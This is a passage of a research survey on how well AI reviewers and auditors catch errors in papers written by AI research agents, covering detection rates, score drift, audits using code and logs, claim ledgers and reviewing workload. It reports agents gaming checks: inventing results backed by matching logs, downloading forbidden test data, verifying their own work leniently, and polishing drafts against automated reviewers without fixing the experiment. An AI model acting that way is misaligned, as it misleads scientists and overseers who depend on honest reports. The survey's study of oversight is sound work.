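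However, the simulated reviewer had an advantage because its review stayed the same apart from the new comment, while a real reviewer writes a new review each time and much of it changes arbitrarily. The test also measures only averages, which would barely change if a reviewer caught one flaw in ten and mentioned it in a single sentence. So the result shows that these reviewers didn't respond reliably to broken reasoning, but some may have noticed it occasionally.

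Some of the planted flaws may also have been too mild to matter. Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed with each other only slightly (0.20 after correcting for chance). The strongest reviewers in the study ran on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old models. No one seems to have published a rerun on a 2026 model, so the newer evidence comes from easier tests, which measure whether a review mentions a known error.

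### Planted and confirmed errors

*Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) introduced CLAIM-BENCH, which tests whether a model can read a full paper and identify its claims and the evidence offered for each, even when the two are in different sections. A reviewer needs this skill to judge a conclusion, but it isn't enough. A model could correctly connect "four points higher" with the scores 84 and 80 without checking whether those two runs are a fair comparison. The six models in the study, like the reviewers in the altered-conclusion test, predate the current generation.

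Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 contradictions in 55 ICLR 2026 submissions. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, found 12.1% of them. A short instruction to cross-check the paper raised this to 22.2%. The models did best on invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant beside a p-value of 0.08. Without the added instruction, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as text saying that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current reviewers. The improvement from the added instruction is more useful, because it suggests that a reviewer given a generic prompt may not attempt this kind of check.

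Biswas and colleagues found a similar effect in a stronger system. They had a language model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's AAAI conference, then compared their staged reviewer with a single review prompt. The table shows the share of errors that each review mentioned, as judged by another model.

| Type of error | Single prompt | Staged reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
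| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Asking about one kind of problem at a time clearly helps, but the final review still omitted some of the errors detected earlier. The stage devoted to significance detected 53% of significance errors, while the final review included only 45%. The test has no separate category for conclusions that don't follow from the results, and it doesn't count false alarms.

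Real errors are a better test than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) presents SPOT, a set of manuscripts with errors that their authors had acknowledged or that had led to a retraction. The best system in that study found 21.1% of the errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later test on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%), and Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

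PAT first divides the paper into segments, such as the theory or the experiments, and gives the denser ones more computing time. An agent examines each segment with the whole paper as context. A final agent then merges the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to check that cited papers and theorems exist. Jayaram and colleagues explain that they didn't simply run the model many times because a person would have to read too many complaints to find the critical error. If each run listed ten problems and had a one in ten chance of including that error, ten runs would be expected to find it about once, among roughly a hundred complaints.

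Some of the rise from 21.1% to 55.2% may be due to grading, because the original grading required a closer match to the known error. With only 29 errors, the 95% confidence interval for PAT's result runs from about 74% to 96%. Jayaram and colleagues don't report precision for these papers. Precision would be hard to calculate anyway because, as *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* warns, a manuscript may contain genuine errors that nobody has recorded. Still, if a single call to a general-purpose model finds more than half of the errors in a set like this, the poor results from 2025 are out of date, at least for this kind of error.

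Proofs are well suited to review from the paper alone. A proof is supposed to be complete on the page, so a reader with enough skill and patience can check every step. A reader can't check an experiment this way, because it happens elsewhere and the paper only reports it.

### How many of the complaints are right

The best recent figures on false alarms come from checks of whole reviews. Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol compare the weaknesses listed by two versions of Claude Opus with the text of 30 papers. The text supported 87% of the weaknesses from Opus 4.6 and contradicted 8%. For Opus 5.5, it supported 83% and contradicted 5%. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. At these rates, a typical Opus 5.5 review would contain four or five weaknesses that the text doesn't support, including one or two that it contradicts. These figures depend on an AI model's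 judgment, and a weakness that the text supports can still be trivial.

The models' reviews also differ on whether a paper's claims go beyond its evidence. On the same sample of 24 papers, GPT models flagged claims as going beyond the evidence in 50% to 79% of their reviews, depending on the version, while Gemini models did so in 17% to 33%. Without human experts' judgments of the same papers, nobody can tell whether the GPT models flag overclaiming too often or the Gemini models flag it too rarely.

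### Scores change with the model

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study from October 2026 that produced nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten reviews of each paper under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for only about a third.

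The reviewers are more consistent than the 56.5% suggests, because a paper counts towards it only if all ten of its scores are identical. If each review had a one in eighteen chance of departing from the paper's usual score, about 56.5% of papers would still get ten identical scores. The differences were also small, with all ten scores within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the two most consistent reviewers changed their rating in only 5% to 6% of cases when they reviewed a paper a second time.

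The choice of model makes a much bigger difference. The same study had six AI reviewers rate 150 papers. Haiku gave an average score of 3.95 and rated 7% of the papers a weak accept or better, while Flash gave an average of 8.08 and rated 96% that highly.

A new version of the same model can reverse most verdicts. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave 62% of 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions a score on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave only 10% such a score. Rerunning either version on a smaller sample changed the verdict on just one paper. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't close the gap. The two versions ranked papers much more similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers. An AI reviewer's score is therefore fairly weak evidence about a paper until somebody has compared that exact version with human judgements.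 If an agent revises its paper until the score passes some threshold, the paper may pass only because the reviewer is lenient.

A review's score can also fail to reflect its text. In one case, four models read a paper that had won an award at a leading conference. All of them noticed the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Guo concludes that models are better suited to finding possible problems than to deciding how much those problems matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* that AI reviewers have accepted fabricated papers at high rates in tests.

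Disclosing weaknesses doesn't seem to lower a paper's score. Guo deleted the statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers and compared the reviews with those of copies missing the same amount of background text instead. The papers without these statements ranked about one percentile point lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent writing for such a reviewer would have little reason to hide the weaknesses of its experiment.

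Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same things. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes. A December 2026 study by Wei and colleagues, described in Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), combined reviews by eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions. Together they still failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ones. (Some of the human complaints may have been wrong or unimportant, so the models didn't necessarily miss that many real problems.)

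### The case for using them

People who have received these reviews mostly like them. At AAAI-26, all 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review received one clearly labeled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside the human reviews. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours for under a dollar per paper.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The widest gap was on identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues and contained somewhat more technical errors. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% said the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had overlooked points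 a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey was voluntary and recorded opinions, so it can't show how many of the errors were real. The conclusion that people and AI reviewers notice different things still seems sound, and it is consistent with the weaknesses missed in Wei and colleagues' study.

Authors can judge a criticism better than reviewers can, since they know what they did. Google offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines of STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said it had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of its comments. The second figure is more encouraging for this report, because many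 papers lack an experiment they need to support their conclusions. But only about 65% of the ICML authors and 56% of the STOC authors described PAT's feedback as mostly or entirely factual, and the problems they reported included false claims that a valid proof was wrong.

The comparison with people that most favors AI reviewers is King and Worthington (2026), *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They took 124 papers from a Harvard-based service that pays carefully chosen experts to review drafts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. GPT-5.5 judged the reviews without being told which were human, and former journal editors did the same for a sample. The AI reviews did better on every measure, and about a third as many of their claims were incorrect. King and Worthington also tested obvious objections, for example by rewriting the human reviews in the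 AI's style to see whether the judge simply preferred that style.

Even so, they compared the quality of the reviews and didn't test whether either kind catches conclusions that don't follow from the experiments. The service asks its reviewers to be comprehensive and constructive, and tells them not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. Under these rules, a short review that identifies one fatal flaw could be rated below a long list of sensible suggestions. The long list may well be more useful to an author improving a draft, but someone deciding whether to believe the paper needs to know about the flaw.

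### Errors with and without a sign in the text

A better model can improve on all these results only up to a point, because some errors leave no sign in the manuscript. Each pair below contains an error that a careful reader could find and a similar one that no reader could.

| Visible in the paper | Invisible in the paper |
|---|---|
| The abstract and the results table give different numbers | Both give one run's score as the mean of five |
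| The paper calls a worse score an improvement | The score is invented but plausible |
| No experiment isolates the component that gets the credit | The code never applies that component |
| A claim about all image tasks comes from one dataset | The test set overlaps with the training set |
| The gain is smaller than the reported spread between seeds | The method is the best of twenty, and the paper mentions only one |

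Errors visible in the paper are mostly faults in the explanation or the scope. Current models can catch at least some of them, as the AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluation did. Errors that the paper doesn't show mostly concern where the numbers came from, what the code did and which runs the agent left out. Liu and colleagues report that an AI judge looking for such errors in Luo and colleagues' test papers was 53.7% accurate with the manuscript alone and 81.5% accurate when it also had the logs and code.

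How much a reviewer can detect depends on how much the author discloses. A reviewer can see that a gain is within the noise only if the paper reports the spread between seeds. If it doesn't, a good reviewer will ask for the spread and for the number of variants the agent tried, but can't tell from the manuscript whether the answers are true.

Pre-submission tools will probably reduce the number of errors that reviewers can detect from the paper alone. An agent can run an automated reviewer on its own draft, then correct the abstract, narrow the claims and add missing caveats without changing the experiment. If the draft describes a noise filter that the code never applied, the revised paper will still describe it, and the next reviewer will have less reason to doubt the description.

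## Auditing with code and logs, and keeping records that allow it

An auditor with access to code and logs can find many of the errors that leave no sign in a manuscript. Researchers have measured how much this access helps, mostly by planting errors and counting how many an AI auditor finds.

### The same auditor with and without the files

Luo and colleagues made the first direct comparison of audits with and without code and logs, using projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. For each of the four faults they had studied, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without. Some faults were too rare to collect, so the team planted them. To create a leak, for example, they edited a project's code to include the test set in the training data, and changed the logs to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, then judged each case twice, first from the paper alone and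 then with the code and logs as well.

| Fault | Found, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Found, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, about what guessing would achieve, to 74.0%. Liu and colleagues cite slightly higher figures, presumably from a different version of the study, which support the same conclusion.

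The false alarms are better evidence of the model's skill than the paper-only score is. About 72% of the auditor's flags were right in this test, where half the cases had the fault. If only one paper in ten had it, about 22% of the same auditor's flags would be right. The auditor also had an easier job than a real one, since its instructions named the fault and gave rules for detecting it. It still missed a third of the cases of post-hoc selection, despite having all the logs. A current model would probably do better.

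### Altered claims in a research record

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested much newer auditors in *DiscoveryAgent*. DiscoveryAgent is a research agent that works in rounds, with one hypothesis per round. A director agent sends requests to helper agents, and the system saves each request with the helper's report and a copy of any code at that point. A separate audit agent can search this record, rerun analyses and answer a scientist's questions about them.

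Three agents had each built a program to classify variable stars, which change in brightness over time. The team took 50 claims from each agent's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections of claims. With DiscoveryAgent's full record, an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965, which is roughly equivalent to missing one altered claim and wrongly flagging one unaltered claim in every 50. Its F1 was 0.268 when it had only the report.

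A checker that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67, which is higher than the second figure. Unless the auditor's flags were worse than chance, it must have flagged only a few claims and caught about four or five of the 25. Flagging so few is reasonable when a report gives a plausible number and the auditor has nothing to compare it with.

The test also covers only errors that contradict the record. If DiscoveryAgent had analyzed the data wrongly but reported the result faithfully, the claim would have matched the record. Queen and colleagues likewise say their results measure error detection in traces, not scientific correctness.

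### Evidence that is present but hard to find

The other two agents had also left extensive files. Kosmos supplied 50 packages of notebooks, transcripts and outputs, and a general coding agent left one large folder of logs, code, data and figures. Auditors did worse on both sets of files than on DiscoveryAgent's record, and the gap grew when the auditor ran on a weaker model. The errors missed by the strongest model show why:

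- The Kosmos report gave the share of stars with data in one color band as 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed. The summary of the dataset didn't contain the figure and merely pointed to another file that did.
- Another altered claim put the rate of confusion between two rare types of star at 34% instead of 43%. Five of nine auditors caught it. The correct value was in a notebook's output but not in the main results table.
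- In the coding agent's folder, several summaries mixed scores from different versions of the model. Two of nine auditors missed inflated scores for rare types of star.
- The team had deleted a warning that the coding agent used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was spread over separate experiments.

The deleted warning is probably the hardest of these to catch, even with tidy files, because the report contains no statement to check against them. The auditor has to work out from the experiments what the report should have disclosed.

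DiscoveryAgent's advantage held when the team adjusted for the type and difficulty of the altered claims. But the comparison covers only one research problem, and DiscoveryAgent's developers ran it.

### People working with an audit agent

In a small trial, eight reviewers had an hour each to find errors in a paper about another DiscoveryAgent project, which predicted the effects of mutations on proteins. Queen and colleagues had inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Four reviewers received the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved records and the audit agent.

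Reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 inserted errors, and the others found 0.25, or one error among four people. Of the 33 problems the first group reported, 14 matched an inserted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the second. The first group's other 19 reports weren't necessarily false alarms, since a paper written by an AI agent may well contain errors that nobody inserted.

The difference is large, but the group with the records also had an AI assistant, while the other group had neither. Many scientists would now use an AI assistant to read the code anyway. A third group with an assistant but no records would show how much the records contribute.

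Audits of DiscoveryAgent's own work also found real errors. In an early run of the protein project, the agent had downloaded the test data despite instructions not to. The audit agent identified the round in which this happened, and the team went back to the state saved after round 5, blocked the source and continued. In a genetics project, an audit undermined the conclusion of a whole round by showing that the agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as relatives.

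A third case concerned interpretation. DiscoveryAgent had found that one class of genes was unusually rich in potential drug targets. When the scientist and the audit agent adjusted for how well documented each gene was, most of the association weakened, and only the link to small-molecule drugs held. The original analysis hadn't considered documentation as an explanation. These cases suggest that a good record can help with checking design and interpretation as well as copied numbers, at least when an expert asks the questions, though they don't give a detection rate.

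### Errors that every file repeats

A record can be complete and well organized but still wrong. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this with CrossAudit, a product that combines fixed program checks with an AI auditor. Dong took 74 correct solutions to small scientific programming problems and produced a log, a results file and a short report for each, in both a clean and a faulty version. In 49 of the faulty versions, the files were inconsistent with one another. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value into all three files, either 5% off or a thousand times too large.

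The program that traces each reported number to its source flagged all 49 disagreements and none of the 25 consistent errors. The AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25, although two of those flags were based on wrong calculations. It usually worked out the correct answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, but the report gave 1,000. An auditor can do this for a short formula, but somebody has to rerun the code to check a neural network's accuracy, because the auditor can't work that out by reading the training code.

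The AI auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean versions. Dong read the flags and found that eight correctly identified mistakes in the test materials, which leaves four false alarms. Models made all the ratings in the study, including those of whether a flag was sound.

If an agent invents a result and then writes the log, the results file and the paper from it, all three will agree even though the result is false. Logs protect against this only if the software that runs the experiment writes them and the agent can't edit them. The auditor then has a reason to trust the log over the paper.

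Dong also found that an auditor's instructions can change its verdicts substantially. In a separate test, the AI auditor read programs that each solved one step of a larger problem. When the instructions described the whole problem, it flagged 69% of correct programs at least once in eight readings, partly for not solving the whole problem. When the instructions described only the step, it flagged 36% of correct programs, but it also flagged fewer of the defective ones, 73% instead of 88%. An audit score is therefore hard to interpret without the instructions and the false alarm rate.

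### Checking claims while the research is under way

All these audits start after the agent has finished, and much of the work is matching files to sentences. Some newer systems record the connection as they go. *ScientistOne*, for example, has the agent attach a log line to each number as it writes.

Yang, Li and Li (2026), in *ARIS*, describe an open-source research system whose audit has three stages:

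1. **Experiment integrity.** A reviewer reads the evaluation code and its output. It looks for faults such as "correct answers" that the tested model itself produced, or reported numbers that are missing from the output files.
2. **Results to claims.** Each proposed claim is marked supported, partially supported or invalidated, and goes into a ledger with its evidence. If the experiment behind a claim failed the first stage, the claim can't count as fully supported.
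3. **Claims in the paper.** A new reviewer, with no memory of the earlier conversation, compares the numbers in the manuscript with the ledger and the raw result files.

A paper might claim that method A beats its baseline by four points, 84 against 80. An auditor might find nothing wrong in the first stage, because the runs were real. The second stage should reveal that the average gain across seeds is only 0.6 points. The third is a specific check for whether the paper presents its best seed as a typical result.

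The agent that did the research may give reviewers only file paths and the purpose of the review, not a summary of its work. This precaution is sensible because agents verified their own work leniently in Lee and colleagues' traces. By default, the reviewer also comes from a different model family, for example a GPT model reviewing a Claude model's work.

The evidence that any of this improves papers comes from one overnight run of ARIS, which lasted about eight hours. ARIS went through four rounds of review, launched more than 20 experiments and removed claims that lacked support. ARIS's own reviewer raised its score from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. The developers don't generalize from this run or attribute the improvement to the use of two model families. Their audit is advisory, so a failed check lowers a claim's status but doesn't stop the work.

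Dong's results don't settle whether the second model family helps. On scientific programs, an auditor from another company found far more defects than the model that wrote the code. But the two models differ in ability, and the outside auditor also flagged more correct programs. On ordinary programs, a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the code found 26 percentage points fewer defects than the outside auditor when only serious objections counted. When any objection counted, it found 25 points more. In both comparisons, the auditor that found more defects also raised more false alarms. A fair test would compare equally capable auditors at the same false alarm rate.

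### Mismatched claims and claims nobody can check

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, a system that follows a claim from published evidence to an idea, from the idea to the code, and from the experiment to the conclusion. It stores the source passages behind each idea. Before an experiment starts, it writes a "validation contract" that specifies the baseline, the permitted changes and the files the agent must produce. Separate validators inspect these before the work moves on.

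The contract matters because ideas change during implementation. In a traffic forecasting project, the plan was to add a correction to an existing model's predictions, but the first version replaced the model, so its score didn't measure the effect of the planned correction. Later versions restored the original model. When a test showed that removing one component barely changed the error, XCIENTIST replaced that component. In another project, the complete system answered questions better with fewer words of context, but some component tests were missing, so the report limited its conclusion to the system as a whole.

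Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other agents on three research tasks. An audit with a fixed budget sorted each claim into supported, mismatched or unverifiable. GPT-6-Astra, which had web access, then searched longer for evidence about the unverifiable claims. The table totals the study's counts. A claim can be counted more than once because the audit checked each step separately.

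| Agent | Checks | Mismatched at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatched after the longer search | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 (1%) | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 (8%) | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 (14%) | 9 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 (19%) | 7 |

In the first audit, EvoScientist had about the same rate of confirmed mismatches as XCIENTIST, just under 1%. But the auditor couldn't check half of EvoScientist's claims, and the longer search found eight more mismatches among them. So a low rate of confirmed mismatches can result from missing records as well as from careful work.

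The study's own measure, the claim drift rate, combines mismatched and unverifiable claims. XCIENTIST's rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, depending on the task and step, and was always lower than the other agents' rates. Most of the advantage came from fewer unverifiable claims, which makes a paper easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

The audit judged each agent on its own claims, and XCIENTIST made about three times as many as each of the others. If many of these were easy to support, that alone would raise its percentages. People reviewed 20 of the automated labels and kept 14. They changed the other six to "supported", five of them after finding records that had been missing. Wang and colleagues didn't test the parts of XCIENTIST separately, so the study can't show whether the contracts, the stored passages or something else made the difference.

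A claim can also match a wrong entry in the agent's records. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that takes notes on a manuscript and cites them in its review. Two people checked 120 points from its reviews and found that the notes supported 98.3% of them, but only 87.2% of the notes were faithful to the manuscript. The reviewer had misread tables or read more into a result than the paper supported. If a claim ledger consists of an agent's notes, an auditor also has to check the notes against the raw files.

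### A project that stopped when its test failed

Some record-keeping systems have rules that neither an agent nor a researcher can ignore unnoticed. In Zhou and Yu (2026), *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, a script assembles the manuscript from registered sources, so nobody types a reported number by hand. The system stores a digital fingerprint of each source file so that any later edit can be detected. Automated checks block material that breaks the rules and log every refusal. Another program marks the sentences that should have evidence attached, so a writer can't avoid a check by leaving a claim out of the register.

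Zhou and Yu observed this system in a study of how provincial funding guidelines from different years are related. The project had fixed its main test in advance, along with a rule for stopping if the test failed. The test used years of data that the researchers hadn't read, and it failed. They withdrew the claim and went back to revising the plan instead of looking for a more favorable interpretation.

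This shows that a stopping rule can work when following it means its authors lose a result. It doesn't show how often researchers would obey one, or whether the system improves their work. Zhou and Yu had no control group, studied their own laboratory and make no claim about research quality. Many of their planned measurements were missing or undefined. The fingerprints can prove that a file hasn't changed, but not that it was right to begin with.

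### What a passed check certifies

Even with better records, no tool can establish by itself that what it checks matches the paper's claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates the claim in the paper, the artifact that a tool checks, and the tool's verdict. A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artifact, but an AI system usually produced that artifact from the claim and may have misrepresented it. For example, a statistics program may compute a test correctly on the wrong group of patients.

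The clearest examples come from mathematics. Lean is a program that checks whether a formally written proof follows from the axioms. Someone must first translate the theorem from ordinary mathematical language into Lean's language. Bastounis and colleagues, as reported by Eigner and colleagues, documented translations that Lean accepted even though they changed the meaning. One used m + 5 derivatives in an estimate where the original used m + 4. Another replaced "odd" with "prime". A third relied on Lean's convention of assigning 0 to a quantity that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined.

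An AI translator that keeps revising its text until Lean accepts it can make this worse, because it then succeeds whether or not the text keeps the original meaning. Agreement among several AI systems doesn't solve the problem either, since they may all misread the sentence in the same way.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful. That result covers every possible text, including deliberately difficult ones, so a typical theorem may still be easy to check. A mathematician who knows Lean can often compare a short statement with its formal version quickly.

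### Why an experiment needs more judgment than a proof

Once Lean has accepted a proof, readers can know that the formal statement is true without reading the proof. They still have to check that the statement and its definitions express what the author meant. An author who wants to know whether their own argument was right also has to check that the formal proof follows it. An experiment needs further checks even when the code correctly implements the plan.

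| | Computer-checked proof | Comparison of method A with baseline B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A theorem in ordinary mathematical language | A is more accurate because it filters noisy labels |
| Artifact | The formal statement and proof | The code, data and settings |
| Verdict | Lean accepts the proof | A leads by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.87 |
| What the verdict establishes | The formal statement follows from the axioms | These programs produced these scores in these runs |
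| What remains | Whether the formal statement means what the author meant | Whether the code implements A, the comparison is fair, chance could explain the lead, the filter caused it, and the result holds elsewhere |

Further runs can help answer some of the questions in the last cell, but someone has to decide which experiments to run and how much their results show. For example, getting the same result on a second dataset makes a claim about images in general more credible, but no number of datasets can prove it with certainty.

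Eigner and colleagues draw the same distinction for statistics. One of their tools runs each analysis in both Python and R. If the results agree, the calculation is probably right for that analysis plan and those data, but the plan may still be the wrong way to answer the question.

### Frozen claims and human decisions

To fix this, they propose first freezing the list of claims before any tool runs, so nobody can replace a difficult claim with an easier one. Each tool then works from the original wording, not from another tool's code. The AI also has to translate each artifact back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only". If that sentence is narrower than the claim, the auditor records a deviation.

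The auditor also changes one assumption, constant or piece of data at a time and repeats the check. If the claim depends on an assumption but the check still passes without it, the check never used that assumption. For method A, the auditor would turn off the noise filter and see whether the scores change.

A person steps in at four points:

1. Before the run, they state the claims and what would count as success.
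2. After the tools have run, they review how the system interpreted ambiguous wording.
3. After the audit, they decide what to do about each deviation. They can order another attempt, accept it with a label, approve a new version of the claim or give up the claim.
4. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts and decide what to change in the paper.

A frozen claim can still change, but the change needs approval and the old version stays on record. This matters because a failed experiment is often a good reason to revise the hypothesis.

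In a small demonstration, one claim was that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five decimal places. The system tested two readings of the claim separately, refuting that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proving that it rounds to 0.37. Only the author can say which reading they meant.

The demonstration used two mathematical claims and covered only the tool checks, not the later audit or the human decisions. Eigner and colleagues haven't measured how many errors the method catches, how much time it takes or how well a careful reader would do without it. They also acknowledge that one AI system wrote both the code for all the tools and the translations back into words, so it could have made the same misreading each time.

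The method also relies on someone who knows what the claim was supposed to mean, and there may be no such person when an AI agent chose the hypothesis and wrote the paper by itself. The best standard is then probably what an informed reader would take the claim to mean, because other researchers will rely on that reading. By that standard, "method A works because it filters noisy labels" is a causal claim, even if the agent's plan called only for comparing average scores.

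## Whether checking can keep pace with the number of papers

Nearly every check described so far needs a person to write a rubric, confirm a flag or decide what a claim means. That is manageable for a benchmark of 135 papers, but large conferences now receive tens of thousands.

### The load in 2026

AAAI-26 received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, from 75,000 authors. The organisers tripled the program committee to 28,000 people to handle them (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. ICLR's 2026 conference received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each (ICLR, 2026).

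ICLR 2027 is much larger, with about 60,000 submissions according to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026). That isn't an official count, but Guo's analysis covered 36,464 submissions with three public reviews, so the number has nearly doubled in a year, if not more. At three reviews per paper, 60,000 submissions would need 180,000 reviews, or ten from everyone who reviewed for ICLR 2026.

Journals have the same problem. Submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tripled in a year, and single-author submissions rose thirteenfold, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. TMLR's editors rejected about 6% of submissions without review (desk rejection) in 2023, and now reject about 53% this way. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that turned a paper away because it had nobody to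 review it.

These counts include papers by people who used AI only to polish their English, so they don't measure how many papers AI agents wrote. Agents' share of research seems to be growing. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Testing seems to be falling behind. In a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and 25% said it had shrunk.

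### Thirty hours of research, one hour of grading

The best argument that checking can keep up comes from *Into the Unknown*. Lee and colleagues report that the agents took 1,942.81 hours to produce the 135 papers and the AI judge took 62.95 hours to grade them. That is about 14.4 hours to produce each paper and 28 minutes to grade it, a ratio of about 31 to 1.

Grading can also run in parallel. At 28 minutes each, 60,000 papers would take 28,000 hours, which a thousand copies of the judge could finish in little more than a day. AAAI-26 produced AI reviews of nearly 23,000 papers in that time, although those reviews were based only on the manuscripts.

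The ratio partly reflects how slow some agents were. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a median of 19.5 hours per paper, while GPT-5.6-Sol took 2.9, so the ratio for a typical GPT-5.6-Sol paper is about 6 to 1. Faster agents will lower the ratio further unless the judges also speed up.

### What the 28 minutes leave out

Before grading could start, ten scientists had to propose research directions, define success, and make 112 edits to the draft rubrics and specifications. Each rubric was then used to grade nine papers. At a conference, nearly every paper has its own question, so the same effort would produce a rubric for only one paper. A model could write the rubrics without help, but then nobody would have confirmed that they cover the right things.

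The judge also had files to read. Lee and colleagues required every agent to submit code and logs, but most of the papers still came with inadequate records. The number checker from *Beyond fabrication* skipped 36 of the 135 papers, mostly because their result files were too large.

On the other 99 papers, that checker extracted an average of 147 numbers. If it certifies 23% of them, about 113 per paper remain for another kind of review. At two minutes each, a person would need nearly four hours per paper, and 10,000 such papers would leave over a million numbers to review. An AI verifier can sort most of them, but about one in nine of its approvals in the labeled sample was wrong. Judging whether an explanation fits the data is also harder than tracing numbers.

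Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that better AI alone won't close this gap. An improvement in generation lets one person produce many more papers, but a checker has to be run on each one. Producing a plausible paper also used to take enough work to keep many bad papers out. Ma expects paper mills and careless authors to exploit any system that rewards plausible text, even if the best models become reliable, because nobody has to use the best models.

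The point about scaling seems too strong for automated checking, which can run on thousands of papers at once, but it holds for human checking. If automated checks are easy to run and human attention is scarce, whether checking can keep pace depends on how many papers the automated checks flag for human review, and how many of those need it.

### How many of the flags are right

A checker might screen 10,000 papers, catching 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the good ones. How useful its flags are would depend on how many of the papers are bad.

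| Share of papers that are bad | Bad papers flagged | Good papers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Bad papers among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | 14% | 40 of 8,860 (0.5%) |
| 20% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 800 of 8,000 | 67% | 400 of 7,600 (5%) |
| 84% | 6,720 of 8,400 | 160 of 1,600 | 98% | 1,680 of 3,120 (54%) |

If 20% of papers are bad, 1,600 of the 2,400 flags are correct. If 2% are bad, only 160 of the 1,140 flags are correct, so most of the authors under suspicion have done nothing wrong. The bottom row uses the share of papers that failed on integrity in Lee and colleagues' audit. At that rate, nearly all flags are correct, but a paper without a flag is still more likely to be bad than good.

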